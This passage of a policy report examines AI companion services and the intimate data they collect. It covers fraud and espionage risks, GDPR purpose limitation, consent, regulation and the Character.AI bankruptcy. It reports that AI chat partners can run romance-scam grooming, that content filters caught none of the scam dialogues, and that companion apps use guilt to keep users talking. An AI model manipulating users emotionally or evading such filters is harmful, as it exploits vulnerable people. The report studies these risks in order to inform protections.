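This result is striking, but the sample is small and the comparison is imperfect. The two partners recommended different apps, and one app may have been more appealing. The human partners also had far less practice than real scammers, who have spent months doing this. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that installing an app is much less serious than handing over money, and that volunteers who had agreed to chat every day differ from strangers who can ignore a message.

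It is also unclear from the experiment why the AI won. Volunteers praised it for listening and being positive, which suggests emotional skill. But it also followed up after long silences and was as attentive on the seventh day as on the first. An employee fitting the chats around other duties may have found that hard to match, so the AI's patience may have mattered as much as its insight into people.

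The AI partner needed only written instructions and software to handle timing and memory. Ordinary models can therefore already do this part of the scam reasonably well, without training on what people have said in confidence.

Safety systems also have little to detect in friendly conversation, because a fraudster's messages can look just like a good companion's until someone mentions money. The researchers generated 250 artificial dialogues from the first two stages of a romance scam and ran them through three widely used content filters. The filters identified none of the scams, and the only messages they flagged were innocent, although one of the filters had flagged 98% of artificial tax scams.

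OpenAI reported in February 2026 that it had found a partly automated scam in operation. The scammers, very probably in Cambodia, used social media advertisements to send Indonesian men to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. Human operators later took over, using ChatGPT to write and translate emotionally manipulative messages. The scammers' own records suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this. OpenAI concluded that the targeted advertising had probably done much to draw people in.

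### Companion users in sensitive jobs

Intelligence services also have reasons to want intimate information. *Chatbot Honeypot*, a 2023 opinion piece in Scientific American, warned that government and military staff could expose secrets through companion apps. Employers strongly discourage people with security clearances from discussing their work, or the strain it causes, with anyone in their private lives, so a companion that is always available and never judges them may appeal to them. They might reveal something classified, or confide sexual details that someone could use for blackmail.

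The piece mainly warns that an adversary might steal conversations from an honest company or build its own companion app to collect them. The second approach needs no breach, because users would hand over the information themselves, and they rarely check who owns an app or where it is based. The warning is about what could happen, as the piece reports no indication that the most popular apps were exploitative.

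OpenAI's February report describes such an approach made with weaker information. Users who were probably in China drafted emails inviting American state officials and policy analysts to give paid advice to a consulting firm. OpenAI thought the emails resembled a foreign intelligence service's attempts to recruit sources. One user uploaded screenshots of a target's LinkedIn profile and asked for a message tailored to that person's background. OpenAI saw no evidence that anyone had replied.

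A companion log might show that someone is in debt, resents their employer or is having an affair, which would be far more useful to an intelligence recruiter or a blackmailer than a LinkedIn profile showing what that person is proud of.

### Would the ability help with mass persuasion?

Conversation gives a persuader an advantage. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, talking to a model moved people's opinions roughly 40 to 50% more than reading a short message it had written. Companion logs contain many examples of how conversations with real people develop. But most of the campaigns that OpenAI and Anthropic describe spread posts and articles, and seldom lead to a conversation.

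Reach also tends to matter more than persuasive skill. If a campaign talked to 1,000 people and moved each by 10 points, a reward model that added 2.3 points, as Hackenburg's did, would increase the total effect by 23%. Reaching ten times as many people would increase it by 900%. A campaign with a few hundred followers would usually gain more from being shared by a popular account or covered by a sympathetic newspaper than from using a better model.

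Skill learned from companion conversations may not carry over to political persuasion, where supplying facts worked best. Tests of manipulation have also given different results in different domains. A campaign that obtained a companion model's weights would therefore probably have little advantage over one using an ordinary commercial or open model.

The danger would be greater if a campaign gained influence over the companion service itself. Millions of people already choose to talk to a service like Character.AI, so it has the audience and trust that covert campaigns struggle to win. An owner, or a government able to pressure the owner, could instruct the chatbot to favour one side, even if the model had learned nothing from intimate conversations. An average shift of even half a point might matter in a close election, although the experiments so far cannot show whether the effect would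 last until people voted.

### Would it help with targeting individuals?

The case for transfer is stronger here, especially for logs and profiles. A fraudster needs only to find the few people who are likely to respond, and companion data could help with that even if it made no message more persuasive. Suppose, using invented figures, that one in 1,000 people would fall for a scam, but one in 100 among those whose logs show that they are lonely and have savings. Sending the same messages to 10,000 people from the second group would then produce 100 victims instead of 10. Scam workers already spend much of their time on this kind of selection.

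The information would also be directly relevant to the decision the criminal wants to influence, as it was in the experiment with investors. Fraud, recruitment and blackmail all depend on the target's circumstances. A stranger who had read Owen's logs would know from the start that he is separated, awake late at night and afraid of losing his daughter.

Weights trained on companion conversations might transfer better to romance fraud than to politics, because a scammer building trust wants to keep people talking, and Chai rewarded replies that did this. But this is an inference from how the training works, and ordinary models already did well in Gressel's experiment, so a companion model might be little better at fraud than they are. A leaked copy would still attract criminals because no provider could monitor or block its use.

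Stolen logs and profiles are the more serious concern for individuals, because a criminal can replace one capable model with another but has no comparable substitute for what Owen has told only his companion.

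## Purpose limitation: whether data given for comfort may be used for something else

A companion service already has the conversations that a fraudster would have to steal. Whether it may lawfully use them for anything besides companionship depends largely on where its users live. The European Union generally prohibits reusing personal data for unrelated purposes, while the United States mostly holds companies to their own promises.

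### The rule and the compatibility test

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any companion service offered to people in the EU, including American services. Article 5(1)(b), the purpose limitation rule, requires a company to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and forbids later uses that are incompatible with them. Scientific research, statistics and archiving in the public interest count as compatible if there are proper safeguards.

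A company that wants to use data for a new purpose must check that the purpose is compatible, unless the person consents or a law specifically allows the use. Article 6(4) lists five factors to consider:

- any link between the old purpose and the new one
- the context in which the company collected the data, especially its relationship with the person
- the nature of the data, especially whether it is sensitive
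- the possible consequences for the person
- safeguards, such as encryption or replacing names with codes

The GDPR doesn't specify the weight of each factor, and the company makes the assessment itself, at least until a regulator reviews it. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024), in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, consider the criteria insubstantial and somewhat arbitrary.

Every use of personal data also needs a legal basis, such as consent, a contract or the company's "legitimate interest", which counts only if the person's rights do not outweigh it. Lawyers disagree about whether a compatible new purpose needs a legal basis of its own.

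Companies can avoid the compatibility test by declaring a purpose at the start. If Owen's service told him when he signed up that it would train AI models on his messages, training is not a new purpose. The dispute is then about whether the service described the purpose specifically enough and had a legal basis for it. A purpose such as "improving our services" could cover almost anything. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compared ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek and found that all five train on consumers' chats by default.

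### Health and sex life

Article 9 gives extra protection to certain kinds of data, including data about health, sex life and sexual orientation, and data that reveals ethnic origin, religious beliefs or political opinions. Companies may process such data only if an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. Legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions, so it cannot by itself justify training a model on what Owen said about his chest pains.

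Sensitive details are scattered through companion conversations. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the ban on processing sensitive data covers the whole set. Lawyers disagree about how strictly this applies to AI training data that contains sensitive details by chance. A companion service would struggle to argue that it collected such details by chance, because it invites people to confide in it.

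Article 9 may still not cover some of the information most useful for influencing people. Owen's fear that his daughter will forget him is not obviously health data, and neither is his habit of staying online when the chatbot asks about her. The court has interpreted the categories broadly, to include data from which a sensitive fact can be inferred, so a regulator might treat a record of months of low mood as health data, depending on the case.

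### One conversation and four later uses

Suppose Owen lives in the EU and his service told him only that it would use his messages to provide a companion. The table applies the compatibility factors to four later uses of a conversation in which he mentions his chest pain, his daughter and his father's death in hospital. One factor, the nature of the data, counts against all four uses.

| Later use | Link to companionship | What Owen would expect | Possible consequences for Owen | Likely answer |
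|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving the same companion | Close | Probably some use of this kind | Better support, or more pressure to keep talking | Arguably compatible, with strong safeguards |
| Training a general model | Weak | Probably not | The model might reproduce private details | Disputed |
| Training a sales agent | Very weak | No | Pressure to buy, based on his own fears | Probably incompatible |
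| Political messaging | None | No | Covert pressure on his vote | Incompatible |

Even a compatible use would need an exception under Article 9, because the conversation contains health data.

Improving the same companion is the easiest use of the data to defend, but "improving" could mean training it to recognise a medical emergency, which would benefit Owen, or training it to prolong conversations, which mainly serves the company. A regulator would need to know what result the company was training for, and companies rarely publish this.

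A company training a general model could argue that it removes names and that one conversation among billions barely affects Owen. But he was confiding in a companion, and the new model might write software or answer office emails. Even without his name, the text might not be anonymous, because someone who knows him could recognise him from his age, his separation and his father's death.

The law is clearest on political messaging. Another EU regulation, which has applied since October 2025, bans online political advertising that targets people by profiling their sensitive data. It also requires separate, explicit consent before a campaign can target someone using other personal data.

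The test has a serious gap for training, because it covers consequences only for the people whose data the company uses. If a sales agent trained on Owen's chats pressures a stranger, Owen is no worse off. The stranger has rights over their own data but not over the conversations used to train the agent.

### Changes under negotiation

These rules are all still in force, but the EU may soon make AI training easier. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the GDPR and other digital laws. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) describes two of these changes and supports both. A new Article 88c would let companies rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI, and a new exception in Article 9 would cover sensitive data that appears incidentally in training.

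The member states explicitly rejected Article 88c in an earlier draft, Agence Europe reported in April 2026, but on 21 October they agreed a negotiating position that includes a similar article. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that many companies already rely on legitimate interest to train AI, and that the new article would settle a dispute over whether they may. The privacy group noyb (2026) calls the change "digital expropriation". The European Parliament is not expected to adopt its position until February 2027, and any part of the text could change in the negotiations that follow.

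Even if the article becomes law, a legal basis for training would not by itself make training compatible with the purpose for which a company collected the data. The Article 9 exception would also be a poor fit for companion services, since intimate disclosures are hardly incidental to what they offer. A right to object to training may have little practical value because, as ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* notes, there is no obvious way to remove one person's contribution from a trained model.

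### Crisis Text Line and Loris

A dispute over reusing intimate conversations began at Crisis Text Line, an American non-profit whose trained volunteers counsel people by text message. The non-profit let its founder set up a for-profit company, Loris.ai, kept a large share in it, and gave it access to crisis conversations with identifying details removed.

The purpose moved further from crisis support over time. Loris planned to build tools that would teach other people the skills crisis counsellors learn, according to *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* (boyd, 2022). danah boyd, a founding member of the charity's board, voted for the plan. But the BBC reports that Loris used the data to develop AI that helps customer-service agents understand the sentiment in chats. Vice's *Crisis Text Line and the Silicon Valleyfication of Everything* describes one product as a "Grammarly for emotion".

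The charity made the arrangement partly because it needed a steady income and its board had refused to sell the data outright. If a company that taught people to handle difficult conversations succeeded, it could fund the crisis line. boyd was less interested in the money, and hoped that spreading counsellors' skills would leave fewer people needing a crisis line. The terms of service allowed the reuse, and the charity considered the data secure and anonymous.

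Critics questioned both the privacy protections and the purpose of the data sharing. Silicon Republic pointed to research that had identified people from supposedly anonymous records, and to concerns that users had not understood what they were agreeing to. WIRED's *The Real Harm of Crisis Text Line’s Data Sharing* called the focus on identifying details a distraction and asked whether people would keep texting if the helpline told them their conversation would help a for-profit subsidiary build customer-service tools. On this view, the harm is that people in a crisis have to contribute to a business to get help.

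Crisis Text Line ended the arrangement within days of Politico's January 2022 report on it. In *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* (2022), the charity said that Loris had not accessed any data since the beginning of 2020. It asked Loris to delete the data, but the statement did not mention the models Loris had built with that data. Trujillo (2025), writing for the charity, reports that Crisis Text Line never made money from the relationship.

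boyd now thinks the vote was a mistake, but still defends other uses that texters did not explicitly agree to. The charity analyses incoming messages to decide who needs help most urgently, and uses past conversations to train its counsellors. boyd argues that it would be unethical not to use them for training. The GDPR's factors would support much the same distinction. Training counsellors is closely linked to helping people in a crisis, whereas customer-service software is not, and removing names does nothing to bring the purposes closer together.

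### The Replika decision

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has examined how the companion app Replika handles its conversations. It blocked the app in February 2023 and fined its American owner, Luka, €5 million in April 2025.

The Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* describes in unusual detail how a companion company trains its model. Luka told the authority that it collected users' reactions to replies, such as "love" or "meaningless", and their ratings of whole conversations as happy, neutral or sad. It combined these with snippets of the conversations, removed names and other identifiers, shuffled the snippets and used the result to fine-tune its model. Chai and Meta also trained on users' reactions to their chatbots.

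Luka maintained that the training data was no longer personal. It also argued that it did not collect sensitive data, because users shared such details spontaneously and this amounted to explicit consent. If that were right, Article 9 would hardly restrict companion services, since users volunteer almost everything they tell a companion. The Garante did not rule on the argument.

The Garante found three main failings as of 2 February 2023:

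- Luka had not identified a legal basis for each way it used personal data, and its privacy policy gave none at all for developing the model.
- The privacy policy was available only in English, did not distinguish between running the chatbot and developing the model, and did not say how long Luka kept the data.
- Luka did not check users' ages, although it said the service was only for adults.

The authority ordered Luka to correct its privacy policy and improve its age checks. It accepted that Luka had since fixed the first failing by listing its legal bases in a new policy. It did not find a breach of purpose limitation, and its published orders do not require any change to the model.

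The most important question for this topic is whether the legal bases Luka named justify training on users' conversations, and the Garante left that to a separate inquiry. It has asked Luka for its risk assessments, the types of data it used and any steps it took to make the data anonymous. The existing decision shows that a company must name a legal basis and explain its purposes, but it does not settle whether intimate conversations are lawful training material.

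The fine against Luka may not stand, because the Garante's website lists an appeal as pending. In March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the Garante's €15 million fine against OpenAI. According to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close*, the court based its ruling almost entirely on a procedural point, and the ruling could affect other cross-border cases. Luka also objected to the Garante's jurisdiction, saying that the company had an office in the Netherlands, but the Garante found no evidence of one.

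Users have little chance of checking how Replika uses their data. Piispanen, Myllyviita and colleagues studied the app's policies in 2024 for *Smoke Screens and Scapegoats*. In March, one of them asked Luka, Replika's developer, for a copy of the data it held on him, and he had still not received it in August.

### Advertising and company promises

Companies now reuse these conversations for purposes such as advertising. When Meta began using chats with its AI assistant to target ads, it did not let the assistant's users opt out. It excluded the EU, the UK and South Korea at launch, probably because of their privacy laws.

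Meta says it excludes health, sexual orientation, religion, politics, ethnic origin and trade union membership. This list is close to the one in Article 9 and has the same gap. If Owen used Meta's assistant, Meta would exclude his chest pain but might not exclude his separation.

In February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States. Christakis reports that personalised advertising is on by default and, if memory is switched on, draws on past chats and stored memories. The other four services he studied present their chats as free of advertising, but he questions whether this will last.

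The United States has no general federal law on purpose limitation. The main privacy regulator, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), relies on a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, and most of its privacy cases concern broken promises. In 2023, for example, the online counselling company BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million after the FTC accused it of sharing customers' data, which it had promised to keep private, with Facebook and other companies for advertising. The federal health-privacy law would not usually help companion users, because it covers health providers and insurers but not most apps.

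This gives companies a reason to promise little. If a company's policy allows it to use conversations for any business purpose, it can base advertisements on them without breaking a promise. Under the GDPR, a purpose that vague would itself be a problem. The FTC can also act against practices that are unfair even if the company disclosed them, but these cases are harder to prove. The FTC would have had difficulty acting against Crisis Text Line, because its terms allowed the reuse and the FTC has little authority over non-profits.

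Some states go further than federal law. California's privacy law has a purpose limitation rule, and Washington requires consent for many uses of health data, including by apps that the federal law does not cover.

### Binding the model as well as the data

The GDPR offers much less protection once a company has turned conversations into model weights, because it applies to weights only if they count as personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators, thinks that depends on the model. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier therefore propose applying purpose limitation to the model itself, so that developers could train, use and transfer it only for the purposes for which the training data was collected. Anyone training a model would have to prove what those purposes were, even if the data was anonymous.

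They illustrate the problem with an imaginary hospital whose patients donate voice recordings for research. The hospital trains a model that can detect depression from speech, then sells it to an insurance company, which uses it on people who phone for a quote. Even if the patients' data is fully anonymous, the model can be used against people who never donated recordings.

Their argument has three main premises:

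1. A model can affect people whose data is not in it, so the consent and privacy rights of those who supplied the data cannot protect everyone else.
2. Owning such a model gives a company power over people before it uses the model on anyone. Regulators should therefore control who can obtain it, and not wait to deal with each harmful use.
3. People who give data for a good cause reasonably expect that nobody will use it, or a model built from it, to harm others.

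The first premise holds for companion models too, since a tendency learned from Owen would affect everyone who talks to the model. The second is less certain, because no study has shown that training on intimate conversations makes a model better at persuading strangers, whereas a model that detects depression has an obvious use for an insurer.

Under the proposal, a companion company could not sell its model to a call centre or a political campaign. Loris could not have trained customer-service software on crisis conversations, no matter how carefully Crisis Text Line had removed the names. Developers would have to assess how others might misuse a model and register it with an authority if the risks were high. The authority could stop them from publishing the weights and require them to offer access through their own servers instead.

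Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier argue that the EU's AI Act does not already do this. It mostly regulates particular uses of AI, lets the provider define a system's intended purpose, and does not treat passing a model to someone else as a risk. They wrote in January 2024, before the final text was public.

One objection is that a general-purpose model has no single purpose. Suppose a developer trains one on companion chats, medical notes and customer emails. If each dataset limited the model to its own purpose, no use would satisfy all three. Registering the model would make the authorities aware of it but would not solve this problem. A narrower rule could allow developers to use intimate conversations only in separate models built for companionship or crisis support. This would be easier to apply, but it would prevent general chatbots from learning from these conversations how to respond to people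 in distress.

One objection to purpose limitation is that developers cannot foresee every use of a model when they design it. *Response to Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada Consultation Proposals* (2020) discusses this objection and favours asking people for consent when a new purpose arises. That might work for a database, but a company whose model had learned from a million users would have to ask all of them, and could not easily remove what the model had learned from those who refused.

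Enforcement would also be difficult. Nobody can reliably tell from a model's weights which conversations it was trained on, so regulators would depend on the developer's records. A competitor could distil the model and leave no record of where the copy's abilities came from. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier themselves describe serious failures in enforcing the GDPR, and their proposal would give regulators more to do. The proposal would probably work best against established companies that sell or license models openly, and worst against criminals with a leaked copy.

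Purpose limitation also does little to stop manipulation within the original purpose. For example, a companion could make Owen feel guilty for going to bed while still being used for companionship.

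## Whether users can consent to this use

The GDPR lets a company use personal data for an otherwise incompatible purpose if the person consents. In principle, Owen could let his companion service train even a sales agent on what he said about his daughter. For his consent to be valid, he must know what he is agreeing to, agree to each purpose specifically, be free to refuse, and be able to withdraw consent as easily as he gave it. He must also actively agree, so a setting the company has already switched on doesn't count.

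*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman et al., 2025) examined the policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default, and those whose policies mentioned the GDPR relied on legitimate interest instead of consent. A company can still argue that users consented by accepting its terms, and the conditions for valid consent are a good way to judge that argument.

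### Knowing what the model will learn

To find out what the six companies did with chats, King and colleagues had to read 28 documents, including six for OpenAI. Important details often appeared only in help pages, and companies that email users about a new privacy policy may not do so when they change these pages. Few users will read this much. Christakis cites a British study in which 76% of chatbot users lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks. He also cites an American survey in which 45% said chatbot companies should never store health information, and fewer than 29% accepted its use for training.

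Clearer policies would help, but a company can't tell users exactly what a model will learn from their conversations. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot learned to recognise exploitable users by their liking for red, a cue nobody would have thought to include in a consent form. King and colleagues add that isolating the effect of any one piece of training data is practically impossible, so Owen can't know what difference his own conversations would make.

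Informed consent is still possible. People can give informed consent to a medical trial without knowing its results, provided they know what the researchers are testing and what could go wrong. A company knows what result it is training for, even if it can't predict everything the model will learn. It could tell Owen, "We use your chats to teach our model which replies keep people talking." OpenAI's setting is labelled "Improve the model for everyone", and King and colleagues think this wording plays on users' guilt. A companion service could truthfully use either description for the same training, but Owen would be much more likely to agree to the second.

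### One setting for many purposes

Christakis found that companies use words like "improve" for several activities: training future models, adjusting how a model behaves, building safety filters and developing the product. With a single setting, Owen can't agree to some of these and refuse the others.

The companies' settings also differ in what users give up by refusing. Christakis compared five services as they stood on 23 February 2026:

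| Service | Training on chats | Cost of refusing | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | On by default | None; the chat history remains | Rating a reply can allow training on the whole conversation |
| Gemini | On while the service saves the user's activity | New chats no longer stay in the history | Outside Europe, refusing also turns off some personalisation |
| Claude | On by default since September 2025 | No loss of features | Agreeing extends storage from 30 days to five years, unless the user deletes the chat |
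| Grok | On by default | The user keeps access | Rating a reply can override the refusal |
| DeepSeek | Allowed by the policy | Not clearly stated | The policy mentions an opt-out but doesn't clearly explain how to use it |

Anthropic used to train Claude on consumers' chats only if they opted in, but it reversed this default while King and colleagues were preparing their study for publication. The companies generally don't train on business customers' data unless the customer agrees, so asking first is evidently practical when customers have enough bargaining power to insist on it.

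These are general chatbots. Specialist companion apps may offer less choice, and the Mozilla Foundation found that they rarely explain it.

### Refusing without losing a companion

Under the GDPR, consent is suspect if a company makes its service conditional on a use of data that the service doesn't need. This matters more for a companion than for most products. Suppose that after four months Owen opens the app and must either accept new terms that allow training or leave. If he leaves, he loses the only confidant who knows about his chest pains. He could download his old messages and give them to another chatbot, but it might not talk to him in the same way.

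Kirk and colleagues found that some people come to rely on chatbots, especially when they discuss emotional topics. Attachment doesn't rule out free choice, since people often make sound decisions about those they love. But because users may be attached, the company should make sure they lose nothing by refusing.

How the company asks for consent also matters. It could have the companion say, "Will you let me learn from our talks? I want to understand you better." Neither King and colleagues nor Christakis reports a company doing this, but companion apps already use guilt to keep people from leaving, and the same technique could easily win consent. A plain settings page outside the conversation would be a fairer place to ask.

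### Withdrawing consent after training

Owen can withdraw his consent at any time under the GDPR, but that doesn't make the company's earlier use of his data unlawful. The company would have to stop using his conversations for new training, but it could keep using the model it had already trained. It may also still have some of his chats. According to Christakis, companies can keep chats that staff have reviewed for up to three years after the user deletes them.

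Medical researchers also can't always remove someone's data from results they have already published. Ethics committees generally accept this if participants know about it beforehand. A companion company could likewise warn Owen that withdrawing consent won't affect models it has already trained. It could also wait, perhaps for three months, before training on a conversation, so that someone who confided too much on a bad night would have time to reconsider and delete it before it was used.

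### People who never agreed

Even if Owen's consent is fully valid, he can't consent for his daughter. His conversations describe her birthday, her silences and perhaps her health, and she may not know that the app exists. The same is true of his former wife. The GDPR gives them rights over this information, but they are unlikely to use them against a company they have never heard of. Voice features make the problem worse because, as Christakis points out, they can record other people in the room.

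King and colleagues note that a model can also infer things about people who have never used a chatbot, because its training data contains so much information about other people. Removing names would protect Owen's daughter from being identified, but it would not change what the model learned about influencing a worried father.

Children are a harder case because they generally can't give legally valid consent themselves. King and colleagues found that four of the six companies appeared to include children's chats in their training data. Google trained on teenagers' chats only if they opted in, while Microsoft excluded signed-in users under 18. Anthropic barred under-18s but didn't verify anyone's age when they created an account.

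Kentucky has taken this issue to court. In January 2026, its attorney general sued Character.AI's maker and its two founders in what Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes as the first case of its kind brought by a state. In the complaint, *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2026), the attorney general alleges that:

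- the chatbots induced children to disclose personal information, including about their emotions and health;
- the company used these disclosures, along with records of how children behaved and engaged, to train its model and earn subscription revenue;
- it didn't tell users that it was using children's data to improve the model, and didn't obtain parents' consent.

The state must still prove these allegations. The passages that make them don't describe how the training worked or what the model learned, and other parts of the public complaint are blacked out. If Kentucky is right about the training, the children's agreement would meet almost none of the conditions for consent, because they didn't know about the use, had no separate choice about it, and were too young to decide alone. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats, but that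 would not remove anything a model had already learned from them.

### Asking separately for training

King and colleagues recommend that the law require companies to get users' agreement before training on their chats. A limited version of this rule took effect in China on 15 July 2026 for AI services that offer continuing emotional interaction.

The December 2025 draft went further and would have required each user's separate consent before a company trained on any of their conversations. In *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, Singer and Sheehan (2026) expected regulators to soften or remove this requirement, because almost all Chinese AI companies train on users' conversations and existing standards let them do so unless the user objects.

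The regulators did soften the consent requirement. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that companies now need separate consent only to train on sensitive personal information in the conversations, unless another law provides otherwise. Chinese law defines this as information whose leak or misuse could easily cause harm, such as health data, financial data and the data of children under 14. Owen's chest pain would clearly qualify. His fear of being forgotten might also qualify because the definition is open-ended, but a company could treat it as ordinary conversation.

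The rule also doesn't cover other people's sensitive information. In the translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), it covers the user's own and requires only the user's consent. Owen's daughter would have to rely on China's general privacy law.

Users can copy and delete their chats, but the article that gives them this right doesn't mention models already trained on those chats. Fines under the new rules are capped at 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), but they apply only where no other law sets a penalty, and the general privacy law allows much larger ones.

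A more basic limitation of separate, opt-in consent is that it protects users' privacy much better than it protects them from a more persuasive model. Suppose a companion service with 20 million users asks for permission and only 1% agree. It would still have at least 200,000 conversations, far more than Hackenburg's reward model was trained on. The other 99% would have kept their own chats out of the training data, but they would still talk to the model trained on the chats of those who agreed.

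China's rules partly address this by also banning some conduct even if the user consents. Providers may not psychologically manipulate users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests, make emotional dependence a goal of the service, or keep talking to stop someone from leaving.

### Duties of loyalty and confidentiality

Some legal scholars would rely less on consent. Patients don't negotiate how a doctor may use what they say, because the law and professional rules already require the doctor to act in their interests. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), Jack Balkin proposed similar duties for online companies that invite people's trust and collect sensitive information about them. A fiduciary has a legal duty to act for another person's benefit. A company's duties would be narrower than a doctor's, because people expect it to make money from data, but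 it could not use the data to betray its users.

Companion services fit this idea unusually well, since their product is a trusted relationship. Christakis quotes congressional testimony by Jennifer King that general chatbots have "no fiduciary or professional responsibility" to put users' well-being above their business model. A company with such a duty could not use Owen's fear of abandonment to keep him online, even if he had accepted terms that allowed it. Balkin later argued that the duties should also bind any company that receives the data.

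Lina Khan and David Pozen object in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that a company can't be loyal to users while its managers answer to shareholders who profit from exploiting those users. They fear that a vague duty of loyalty would leave the business model intact and weaken the case for stricter regulation. Doctors also earn money from their patients, but they usually don't earn more for each extra hour a patient feels unable to leave. The duty might work better for a companion that charges a flat fee than for one that sells advertising and so earns more the longer users stay.

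A duty of loyalty to Owen would also do little to protect strangers. A company could fully honor that duty and still license a model trained on his conversations to a firm that owes its own customers no such duty.

As a narrower alternative, lawmakers could give chatbot conversations some of the confidentiality that therapy conversations have, by restricting whom the company may tell and when a court may demand the text. Christakis proposes building part of this into the product through a "Sealed Mode" for sensitive subjects. It would exclude training and advertising, keep personalisation separate from other chats, store conversations only briefly and limit staff access. Encryption would enforce these limits, so users would not have to rely on the company's promises.

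However, someone has to decide when a conversation becomes sensitive. Owen may start by complaining about work and mention his chest an hour later. For a companion service, the sensible solution would be to seal everything by default, but the company would then lose most of its training data.

Therapists get better at their work by listening to patients, and they use that skill with other patients without breaching their duty of confidentiality. A company could argue that its model does the same. The comparison is fair as far as privacy goes, but a therapist remains bound by professional duties when using the skill, whereas a company can copy its model and sell it to someone with different aims.

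### Contextual integrity

In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposes judging privacy instead by whether information moves in a way that fits the norms of the setting where people shared it. Her later work describes each transfer by its sender, recipient, subject, type of information, and terms. A doctor may properly share a patient's diagnosis with a specialist, but not with the patient's employer.

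Owen's message to a companion service is about both him and his daughter, and he expects the service to use it to comfort him. Passing it to a team that trains sales software would change both the recipient and the terms on which he shared it. The theory explains why this would be wrong even if nobody could identify Owen, and it covers his daughter's interests as well. Its conclusions are mostly the same as those of the test for compatible later uses, but it also applies where the GDPR doesn't.

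Companion services are so new that their norms are unsettled. Some users think of their chats as a diary, others as talk with a partner, and a company may regard them as ordinary product data. Nissenbaum allows a new practice to override existing norms if it better serves the purposes of the setting, so a company could defend training that improves emotional support. Her theory also concerns the movement of information, but a model could become more persuasive and harm a stranger without revealing anything about Owen.

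### The case for letting people share

Adults make riskier choices than letting a model learn from their conversations. They join drug trials, publish memoirs about their breakdowns and leave their bodies to medical schools. Someone who has survived a suicidal crisis may want their conversation about it to help others, and it would be patronising to forbid that because they can't predict everything a model will learn. Many users would probably also accept some loss of privacy for a companion that understands them better.

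Training on crisis conversations could be particularly valuable because people rarely describe suicidal thoughts in the direct language of a textbook. A model trained only on textbook examples may not recognise them in a joke or a sudden goodbye. danah boyd made a similar argument, that Crisis Text Line had a duty to train its counsellors on past conversations. A strict opt-in rule could leave out the people who most need help, since someone in despair is unlikely to open a settings page. China's rules require companies to recognise users at risk of suicide and intervene, but generally also require separate consent to train on the health information that would help them do so.

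This is a strong argument for using some conversations to improve crisis support. It supports a general permission to train much less, because a company can ask separately for permission to use conversations for crisis support and keep them out of training for engagement or sales. It could also ask some weeks after the crisis, when the person is better able to decide. Asking later would still miss people who never return, so the company might need to pay volunteers with experience of similar crises to help supply the missing data.

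## The sale of Character.AI's conversations and models

When a companion company fails, its users' conversations may be among the few valuable assets it can sell to pay creditors. Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. It plans to sell the platform, its AI models and adult users' chat histories to a company formed less than three weeks before the auction. The court will consider the sale at a hearing on 7 and 8 December, so the terms could still change.

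### The bankruptcy and the auction

In August 2024 Google took a non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's technology and hired the company's founders. AiSeek's *Character.AI Enters Bankruptcy Sale Process* (2026) puts the licence fee at $2.7 billion. By October 2026 Character.AI had more than $50 million in debt and attributed its failure to high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Lawsuits also hastened its decline. Smalley's *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (2026) reports that at least seven families had sued over suicides or damage to mental health that they blamed on the chatbots.

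Character.AI filed under Chapter 11, which lets a business keep operating while it reorganises or sells its assets. In such an auction, the seller usually agrees an opening offer with one bidder, called a stalking horse, and others can then offer more. Disney made the opening offer for a licence to some of the technology, and the company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC for everything else, including the app and its users' data. Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) sets out the original timetable, and *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) lists the main court filings.

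| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 October | Character Technologies files for bankruptcy |
| 14 October | 39 states and the District of Columbia tell the court they have an interest in what happens to users' data |
| 27 October | The US Trustee, the part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcies, objects and calls for a privacy ombudsman |
| 4 November | The court approves the rules for the auction |
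| 14 November | The company names Smirks and Pangs, formed the day before, as opening bidder at $10 million |
| 18 November | The US Trustee appoints Lucy L. Thomson as consumer privacy ombudsman |
| 20 November | 42 attorneys general object to the sale (Illinois dates the filing 23 November) |
| 1 December | Auction; the company announces the winners the next day |
| 7–8 December | Hearing on whether to approve the sales, moved from 3–4 December |

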